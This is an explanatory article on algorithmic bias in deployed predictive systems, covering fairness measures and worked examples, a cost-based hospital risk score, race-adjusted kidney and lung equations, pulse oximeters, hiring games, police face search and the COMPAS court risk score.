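# Persistent bias in deployed AI systems, from medicine to hiring and policing

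## What counts as bias in an AI system and how it is measured

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats groups of people differently in ways that its stated purpose does not justify. Researchers, journalists and regulators have found it in software that picks patients for extra care, screens job applicants, matches faces for the police, rates defendants for judges and selects welfare claimants for investigation. Often the people in charge already knew of a problem and had tried to fix it.

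Most of these systems are predictive models, programs that take facts about a person and return a number, usually an estimate of how likely an outcome is. Others are language models, the technology behind chatbots, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. The terms for measuring bias come mainly from work on predictive models and apply to language models with little change.

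### Building and using a predictive system

The builders of a predictive system first choose a target, the recorded quantity the model will predict. They collect past examples in which they know the target's value. Then they train the model by having a computer adjust its internal numbers to make its predictions fit the examples as closely as possible. The trained model gives each new person a score. Someone sets a threshold score, above which a person or another program takes an action such as offering an appointment or opening an investigation.

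*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product that follows these steps. The company pymetrics had job applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 converted to "recommend" and scores below 0.5 to "do not recommend". Hiring managers were unlikely to give further consideration to applicants marked "do not recommend".

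Bias can enter at any of these steps, beginning with the target. An employer presumably wants people who will do the job well, but the pymetrics models learned to recognise people who resemble the current staff. If past managers hired mostly one kind of person, a model can reproduce their preference and still look accurate, because it predicts the target well. Resemblance to current staff is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, in this case job performance. The same problem arises when medical spending is used as a proxy for illness, or arrests for crime.

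Training data can have other flaws. It may include too few examples of a group for the model to learn much about them. Records may be less reliable for some people than for others, as when doctors tend to diagnose a disease late in one group. The people a model is used on may also differ from the people in its data, which statisticians call distribution shift.

In training, a model learns to use whatever predicts the target. Deleting race or sex from the data does not stop this, because other variables carry much of the same information. A postcode can indicate race, and in earlier résumé research cited by Bommasani and colleagues, names such as Jamal and activities such as softball indicated race or sex. The pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, and the company aimed to remove bias from every model it produced, yet racial gaps remained in some jobs. A model may also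 rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the model should detect. For instance, if the sickest patients in the data all went to one hospital, the make of that hospital's scanner will predict illness.

Moving the threshold can change who bears the errors even though the model stays the same. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that searches faces in Britain's Police National Database. A false match here means that the software returns a candidate for someone who is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. At 0.9, there were no false matches for any group, but the software missed more of the people who were in the database, and at different rates for each group. It found 98% of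 the Asian subjects, 91% of the White subjects and 87% of the Black subjects.

The last step is the action taken on the system's output. Some pymetrics clients saw applicants in red, yellow and green bands and others saw five tiers, so the same score could lead to different treatment. In British police searches, more than one officer usually reviews the candidates the software returns. Their review may catch the software's errors or add new ones, but the laboratory tested only the software. Actions also affect the next round of data, because an applicant rejected by the system never gets the chance to show that the score was wrong.

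### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's decisions or errors, whatever its cause. Calling it a bias adds the claim that the system's purpose does not justify the difference. A program that invites people to breast cancer screening will select far more women than men, and few would object, because the disease is far more common in women. A police face search that returns more false matches for Black people cannot be justified this way, because false matches serve no police purpose.

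US employment law has the same two-part structure. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. Under its *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a hiring test has an adverse impact when it produces a gap in selection rates large enough to draw scrutiny. Such a test counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it by showing that it predicts performance, samples the actual work, or measures characteristics that matter for doing the work. If two tests do this about equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She is a former EEOC chair and writes as an advocate of these protections,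 but her question fairly summarizes the guidelines' standard.

People who disagree about a system's purpose will also disagree about whether it is biased. If an employer says that a game-based test is meant to find people like its current staff, any gap between groups that comes from the make-up of that staff is justified almost by definition. If the employer says instead that the test finds people who will do well, it has to show that the games predict performance, which Bommasani and colleagues did not set out to measure. Because a narrow enough purpose can excuse nearly any gap, it makes more sense to judge a system by the purpose its operator gives to the public or to a court than by the target in its code.

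A system can be biased even when its figures are equal across groups. If one group is sicker than another and a clinic offers extra care to the same share of each, more of the sicker group's patients who need that care will go without it. The size of the consequences matters too. The National Physical Laboratory counts a face-search system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people concerned at the settings the police use.

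### The measures in a worked example

Suppose a hospital program assesses 100 patients in each of two groups and flags those who probably have a certain illness. Doctors later find out who had it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 50 | 20 |
| People who are healthy | 50 | 80 |
| Ill people the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy people the program flags | 10 | 4 |
| **Base rate**: share of the group that is ill | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
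| **Selection rate**: share of the group the program flags | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| **True positive rate**: of the ill, the share it flags | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| **False positive rate**: of the healthy, the share it flags | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| **Precision**: of those it flags, the share who are ill | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

The program treats the groups alike by two of these measures. An ill patient has an 80% chance of being flagged in either group, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. However, a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B, and the program flags group A two and a half times as often overall.

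Whether that amounts to bias depends largely on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a free blood test, missing sick patients matters most, and the program misses the same share of them in both groups. If a flag led to detention or the loss of a benefit, healthy members of group A would have a serious complaint. The false positive rates differ because the base rates differ. As the history of court risk scores showed, only a perfect program could equalise the true positive rate, the false positive rate and precision across groups with different base rates.

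Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The program is right about 80 people in group A and 92 in group B, but this doesn't show that it serves group B better. A program that flagged nobody would be right about the 80 healthy people in group B and would find none of the sick.

A score is calibrated across groups if it corresponds to the same actual risk in each group. For example, if 60% of the group A patients who score 0.6 are ill, then 60% of the group B patients who score 0.6 are ill too. The table allows a rough check if we treat "flag" and "no flag" as the only two scores. Precision is equal, because 80% of flagged people are ill in both groups. But 20% of unflagged people are ill in group A (10 of 50), compared with 5% in group B (4 of 80), so equal precision does not guarantee calibration. If a doctor sends every unflagged patient home, those from group A are four times as likely to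 be ill as those from group B.

The measures also differ in the information they require. A selection rate requires only the decisions and each person's group. The true positive rate, the false positive rate, precision and calibration also require the correct outcome for each person, which is often unknown. A hospital can follow up its patients, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. The National Physical Laboratory solved this problem by photographing 401 volunteers, so it knew in advance which searches should succeed. Studies of hiring mostly use selection rates instead, but even those can be hard to calculate. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants have no recorded race.

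### The four-fifths rule and the counterfactual test

The best-known rule for comparing selection rates comes from the 1978 guidelines. It takes a group's selection rate and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Across all jobs in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants. That ratio is 0.90, which is above the threshold, but pooling the jobs hides lower ratios in some of them. In the hospital example, the ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4.

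The guidelines present this as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's own conduct has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants untypical. Bommasani and colleagues make the statistical side exact by requiring a second condition, that the following quantity be at least 1.96:

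z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of the two groups together. If the two groups had the same rate, a z of 1.96 or more would arise by chance less than about one time in twenty. With 50 of 100 people selected in one group and 20 of 100 in the other, z is about 4.4. With 5 of 10 and 2 of 10, the impact ratio is still 0.4, but z is only about 1.4, too low to rule out chance.

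The rule is lenient when nearly everyone passes. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio of their pass rates is about 0.95, which easily satisfies the rule, even though the second group fails twice as often.

In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines that gave the four-fifths ratio its official standing, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The agency cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act's provisions on disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that falls harder on one group, because they are part of a statute. Researchers can still use the ratio as a yardstick.

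In a counterfactual test, the investigator runs a system twice on inputs that are identical except for a group marker, such as the name at the top of a résumé, and compares the results. If the results differ consistently over many pairs, the marker itself changes the outcome, and the investigator does not need to know which candidate was better. The method comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers send out made-up applications. In the largest that Bommasani and colleagues cite, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The test detects only the effect of the marker the investigator changed, so a system that ignores names but penalises a postcode would pass a test that changes only names. Swapping names is also impossible in a game-based assessment, which has no name to change.

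### Averages and subgroups

All of these measures are averages over a group, and an average can hide large differences within the group. At the 0.8 threshold, the National Physical Laboratory found a false positive rate of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, roughly midway between the rates for Black women and Black men, because the test included similar numbers of each (60 and 51).

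Comparing groups by sex and race separately can hide a gap. For example, an employer with 100 applicants in each of four groups might select 40 Black women, 60 Black men, 60 White women and 40 White men. Women and men would both have a selection rate of 50%, as would Black and White applicants. But Black women would be selected at two-thirds the rate of Black men, well under the four-fifths threshold. The 1978 guidelines list sex and race as separate categories for record-keeping, so an employer could check each in turn and find no gap.

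The obvious remedy is to split the data further, by sex and race together and perhaps by age, but each split leaves fewer people in each group and makes the rates less certain. It also adds comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, twenty comparisons between groups that do not differ will produce about one apparent gap by chance. Statisticians can demand stronger evidence from each comparison, though the laboratory points out that a stricter test is more likely to miss a real difference.

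## Clinical risk scores in the United States

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programs for people with complicated health problems. The programs provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help in coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide which patients to offer one. By industry estimates, commercial risk-scoring tools are applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

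### A score that predicts cost

The score came from a model that health systems across the country bought from a manufacturer. The model used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race. The model estimated the patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and health systems treated that estimate as a measure of medical need.

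The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the program if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked whether the patients would benefit from the program.

The model therefore predicted spending, although the hospital wanted to find illness. Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar models. Cost is an attractive target because insurers record every payment and sick people usually cost more than healthy ones. Care management programs also exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the manufacturer's decision was reasonable.

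### Equal costs and unequal illness

The researchers obtained data on all the primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were enrolled in risk-based insurance contracts between 2013 and 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. About 71% of the sample had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older people. Outsiders rarely get to see how a commercial model works, but this team had the model's inputs, target and scores, as well as each patient's later bills and health records.

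Their main test was calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same thing in each group:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

R is the score, Y is some later outcome, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. The result depends on the outcome chosen for Y.

Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar medical costs the following year, but Black patients had more active chronic illnesses. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, where selection became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

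Laboratory and clinic measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with equal scores. The gap in blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that this gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and that the gap in blood sugar control implies a 30% difference.

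Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so a program for the sickest people should have taken more Black patients than the score selected. They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the score selected automatically, which means it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. An auditor who compared these rates using the four-fifths rule would have wrongly concluded that the score disadvantaged White patients.

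### Why equal illness leads to unequal spending

The Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic illnesses than the White patients, yet their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than for those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower bills for hospital surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher ones for emergency visits and dialysis, which is roughly what one would expect of people whose illnesses are treated late.

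Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone was insured. The hospital's data don't show the causes, but Obermeyer and colleagues draw two broad explanations from earlier research. One is poverty, which is more common among Black patients. An insured patient may still live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child for an appointment.

Race also affects care directly. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the recommended preventive care. Surveys have long found that Black patients trust the health system less, which some researchers trace partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also found that doctors perceive Black patients differently,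 for example in how much pain they think those patients can tolerate. Each of these factors can reduce the care a sick person receives, and therefore the cost of that care.

Suppose a cost model scores two patients who have the same four chronic illnesses. Patient A, who is White, sees specialists regularly, and the care costs $9,000 a year. Patient B, who is Black, can't get time off work for most of those appointments, so the care costs $7,200. The $1,800 difference is about the average the study found.

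| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 4 | 4 |
| Spending last year | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Forecast of spending next year | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Actual spending next year | $9,000 | $7,200 |
| Selected if the threshold is $8,500 of predicted cost | Yes | No |
| Selected if the threshold is 4 predicted illnesses | Yes | Yes |

The cost forecast is exactly right for both patients, so neither more data nor better statistics would get patient B into the program. If a fifth illness added $1,500 to patient B's bills, the forecast would rise to $8,700 and patient B would qualify. Patient B would then enter with five illnesses, compared with patient A's four, which is close to the real gap of 4.8 to 3.8.

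### Changing the target

To measure the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a selection process without the gap in illness between Black and White patients at the threshold. They repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

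This figure shows how large the gap was, but it does not predict what a better model would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a working model must predict them from the previous year's claims. In a second, more realistic experiment, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. All three excluded race and differed only in their target, which was total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. For each model, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile.

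| Target | Black share of those selected | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected. But it made the model worse at finding expensive patients, whom a hospital might want to select if it aims to save money.

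However, the table also weakens the financial case for predicting total cost. According to research that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management helps prevent medical crises but increases spending on things like primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable cost found more of them than the total-cost model did, and it selected a larger share of Black patients. Even the model trained on chronic conditions was almost as good at finding avoidable costs as the total-cost model.

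Predicting health instead of cost also has problems. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor may have several undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients get less care, a count of diagnoses will probably understate their illness too, though by less than spending does. The number of illnesses is also only a rough guide to how much a person would benefit from the program.

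Doctors had the final say over many of the places, but they did very little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

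The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed the model's target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some bias remained, perhaps partly because the index still included cost.

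### Since 2019

The 84% reduction came from a test on the manufacturer's data. At publication, the researchers and the company were planning to build a better measure of health into a future version of the product, which hospitals would still need to adopt. Because most of these models are proprietary, outsiders cannot easily tell which still predict cost.

The study did change how researchers talk about the problem, which they now often call label bias ("label" is another word for the target). *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, written for people assessing hospital models, lists label bias under the first stage of building a model and uses cost forecasts as its example. It requires assessors to ask whether the target is a suitable stand-in for what patients need.

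In an interview with the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, Obermeyer warned that without great care over the lessons drawn from past data, "we're going to teach algorithms bad lessons". In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (June 2026), a podcast episode from the health policy research organisation KFF, he discussed how far the industry had come since his study.

Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unfair results, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. He wants hospital leaders to audit products for bias before buying them and to require transparency in vendor contracts. Some hospitals do run their own checks. Runquist also notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, with much less known about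 other groups. The 2019 study has the same limitation, since its main analysis compared only Black and White patients at one hospital.

### Equations that used race openly

The cost score was biased even though race was not among its inputs. Other medical formulas did include race, and the best known of them estimates how well the kidneys work. A laboratory measures the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. An equation converts the result into an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A lower eGFR indicates worse kidney function.

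Before 2021, laboratories typically reported two eGFR values for the same blood sample, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund explains in HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The value for Black patients was higher, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

This mattered a great deal for transplants because priority for a kidney from a deceased donor depends largely on how long a person has been waiting. A patient who has not started dialysis begins to earn that priority only when their eGFR falls below 20, the researcher Jesse Schold told CU Anschutz, a medical campus of the University of Colorado. Suppose a race term raised the estimate by 15%. A Black patient who would otherwise score 18 would be recorded as 20.7 and would not qualify until their unadjusted score fell below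 about 17.4. If their eGFR fell by two points a year, the patient would lose about 1.3 years of waiting time. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

In 2021 a new version of the equation, CKD-EPI 2021, dropped race. Black patients now reach the cut-offs for kidney disease and for the transplant list at the same creatinine level as other patients of the same age and sex. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, required hospitals to use race-neutral calculations from July 27, 2022.

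The new equation stopped further delays, but restoring the years that people on the list had already lost required a separate rule. From January 2023, hospitals had to review their waiting lists, and OPTN allowed eligible Black candidates to receive the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation. One candidate told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 back to 2015.

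A study of more than 181,000 adults found that more than 21,000 candidates had gained waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. The study linked the rule to 5.3 additional transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, said the results showed that "reparative approaches" could reduce the harm done by race-based formulas, Lapid reported for Reuters in March 2026.

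The gain is modest, at about half a percentage point of listings. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes over the same period may have contributed, and it measured only the short-term effect. The rule moved some candidates up the queue, as a correction to an unfair queue should, but it did not increase the supply of donated kidneys, so some other candidates now wait longer.

Race has been slow to disappear from the rest of kidney medicine. Another formula rated kidneys from Black donors as lower in quality than those from White donors. OPTN's board approved removing race from it only in June 2024, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *New Policy Will Remove Race, Improve Equity in Transplantation*. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging the country to adopt race-free estimates for decisions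 about medication. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly.

Lung tests had a similar problem. A patient blows into a machine, and software compares the volume of air with the amount predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Many versions also adjusted for race and predicted lower volumes for Black patients. Suppose a Black man breathes out 3 litres. If the software predicts 4 litres without adjusting for race, his result is 75% of the predicted volume. If the adjustment lowers the prediction to 3.5 litres, his result is 86%. A doctor who investigates anything under 80% would follow up only the first result.

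In 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, concluded that doctors should stop considering race when interpreting lung function tests. The aim was to address the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that other specialties are making similar changes.

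The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that removing race from risk scores in a hurry could harm the people the change is meant to help, because racial categories correlate with genetic differences and so carry some medical information. It would prefer medicine to use each person's own genetic profile, but thinks race can be better than nothing until that is possible.

The risk is real because a lower estimate of kidney function (eGFR) has drawbacks as well as benefits. It can get a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but doctors also use eGFR to set the doses of many drugs, and an estimate that is too low could lead them to prescribe too little or withhold a useful medicine. A worse lung result can also lead to treatment, or it can count against someone who needs to pass a medical examination for a job.

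Researchers can test whether a race term makes a formula more accurate by comparing the formula's estimates with direct measurements in each group. Even if the term improves accuracy, the formula still applies one average adjustment to everyone recorded as Black, a category that includes people of very different ancestry. A small gain in average accuracy may also not justify the term if the remaining errors keep people off a transplant list. Runquist offers hospitals criteria for deciding when a model should retain race or ancestry. This seems more sensible than a blanket rule, provided that anyone who wants to keep the variable has to show how patients benefit from it.

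### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter is a small clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment can interfere with the measurement. The devices overstate blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients, which can make a dangerously low level look acceptable.

The error also affects any software that uses the reading. For example, a hospital program might alert a nurse when a patient's oxygen level drops below 92%. If a patient's true level is 90% but the oximeter reads 93%, the program sends no alert, even though it is working as designed and does not use race in its calculation.

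Retraining the program on past records might not help, because those records contain the same inflated readings. They may also show no treatment for low oxygen, since nobody knew the patient needed it. An audit that relied on the recorded readings would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, someone has to compare the oximeter's readings with direct measurements from blood samples.

Researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that pulse oximeters performed worse on darker skin, as Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues point out in a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to address the issue in its 2013 guidance on testing. In 2021 it warned patients and doctors about skin pigmentation and other sources of error, and in 2022 and 2024 it held expert meetings.

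In January 2025 the FDA acknowledged "some accuracy differences" in pulse oximeters between people with lighter and darker skin and proposed new guidance. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, manufacturers would test their devices on more people and classify participants using both the Monk Skin Tone scale, a standard set of skin shades, and an objective measurement. The agency expects some existing oximeters to meet the new criteria without major changes. Undark (2025) reported that the FDA would review data on these devices within 30 days and publish a list of those that passed. Their labels could state that they work across a range of skin tones.

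Lipnick and colleagues welcomed the proposal as a major step forward but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless the FDA refined it. The agency marked the draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), "Not for implementation", and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* page, the new guidance will replace the 2013 version once the agency finalises it.

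Removing race from a formula corrects only the bias that the race term caused. It worked for the kidney equation because the race term raised Black patients' scores. It could not fix the cost score, which never used race, or an oximeter reading that is wrong before any software receives it. Some models can identify a patient's race from a medical scan even when race is not one of their inputs.

Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, call the removal of sensitive data "fairness through unawareness". They note that the remaining variables often reflect past discrimination, as medical spending does. Removing race from hospital records altogether would also make such problems harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the gap in illness only because patients had told the hospital their race.

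## Court risk scores and predictive policing

US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product from Northpointe, now called equivant. A dispute in 2016 over whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants led researchers to prove that several reasonable measures of fairness usually cannot all hold at once.

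In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a 137-item COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the items concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. The software gives separate scores for the risk of reoffending, of violent reoffending and of failing to appear in court. Each runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that other courts also use such scores at later stages.

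### ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's reply

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked for a new arrest within two years. They treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table shows their counts for Black and White defendants and the resulting rates.

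| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |
| **Selection rate** | 59% | 35% |
| **True positive rate** | 72% | 52% |
| **False positive rate** | 45% | 23% |
| **Precision** | 63% | 59% |

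ProPublica focused on the errors and found that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, 48% of White defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the right test was precision, the share of defendants with a medium or high score who were later arrested again. That share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing in both groups. ProPublica answered that this test reflected the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looked very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

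ProPublica's dataset also contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting this error lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changed precision, which depends on how many reoffenders there are. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, hardly changed.

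The score was also miscalibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who read the label the same way for everyone would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why both sets of figures can be true

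Suppose a score assesses N people and a share p of them will reoffend. It correctly flags a number equal to the true positive rate times pN. Precision then fixes how many wrong flags come with the correct ones. At 80% precision, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

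false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain the COMPAS results. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates can differ only because of p/(1 − p), which is larger for the group with the higher base rate. In the earlier hospital example, precision and the true positive rate were both 80%, so the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the group in which half the people were ill and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the group in which a fifth were ill, as in the table.

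In Broward County, the ratio of defendants recorded as reoffending to those who were not, p/(1 − p), was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. Even if precision and the true positive rate had both been 60% in each group, the false positive rate would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants.

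Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People who reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups.

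A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If x is below 1, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0, and the score predicts perfectly.

The three conditions can therefore all hold only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only when one of these is approximately true. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimates.

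A court can still choose which measure to equalise. Chouldechova calculated that if Broward County lowered the Black false positive rate to the White rate while keeping precision equal, the score would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The county could instead set a different threshold for each race, but "high risk" would then mean something different for each, and judges would have a reason to consider race when reading the label.

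As in the hospital example, the choice should depend on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives high scorers the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties were a year apart and Broward's false positive rates applied, then among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than White defendants.

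### Arrests recorded in place of crimes

All these calculations measure reoffending by new arrests. Chouldechova points out that this can mislead, because many offenders are never caught. In 2015, US law enforcement agencies cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

Suppose that two groups have 100 people each, and 40 people in each group reoffend. If police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in group A and half of those in group B, the recorded reoffending rates are 30% and 20%. A score calibrated to these records will rate group A as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. The records will also list 10 reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B as non-reoffenders, so the measured error rates will be wrong too.

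Researchers cannot tell from the Broward County arrest records how much of the gap between 51% and 39% came from differences in behaviour and how much from differences in policing. Retraining the score on more arrests would not tell them either. They would need a separate measure of crime, such as a survey.

### The feedback loop in predictive policing

Predictive policing software also relies on police records, using past crimes to forecast where police should patrol. The Los Angeles police and other US forces used a product called PredPol, whose published algorithm is based on models of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area, and the effect fades over time. PredPol's founders called it race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

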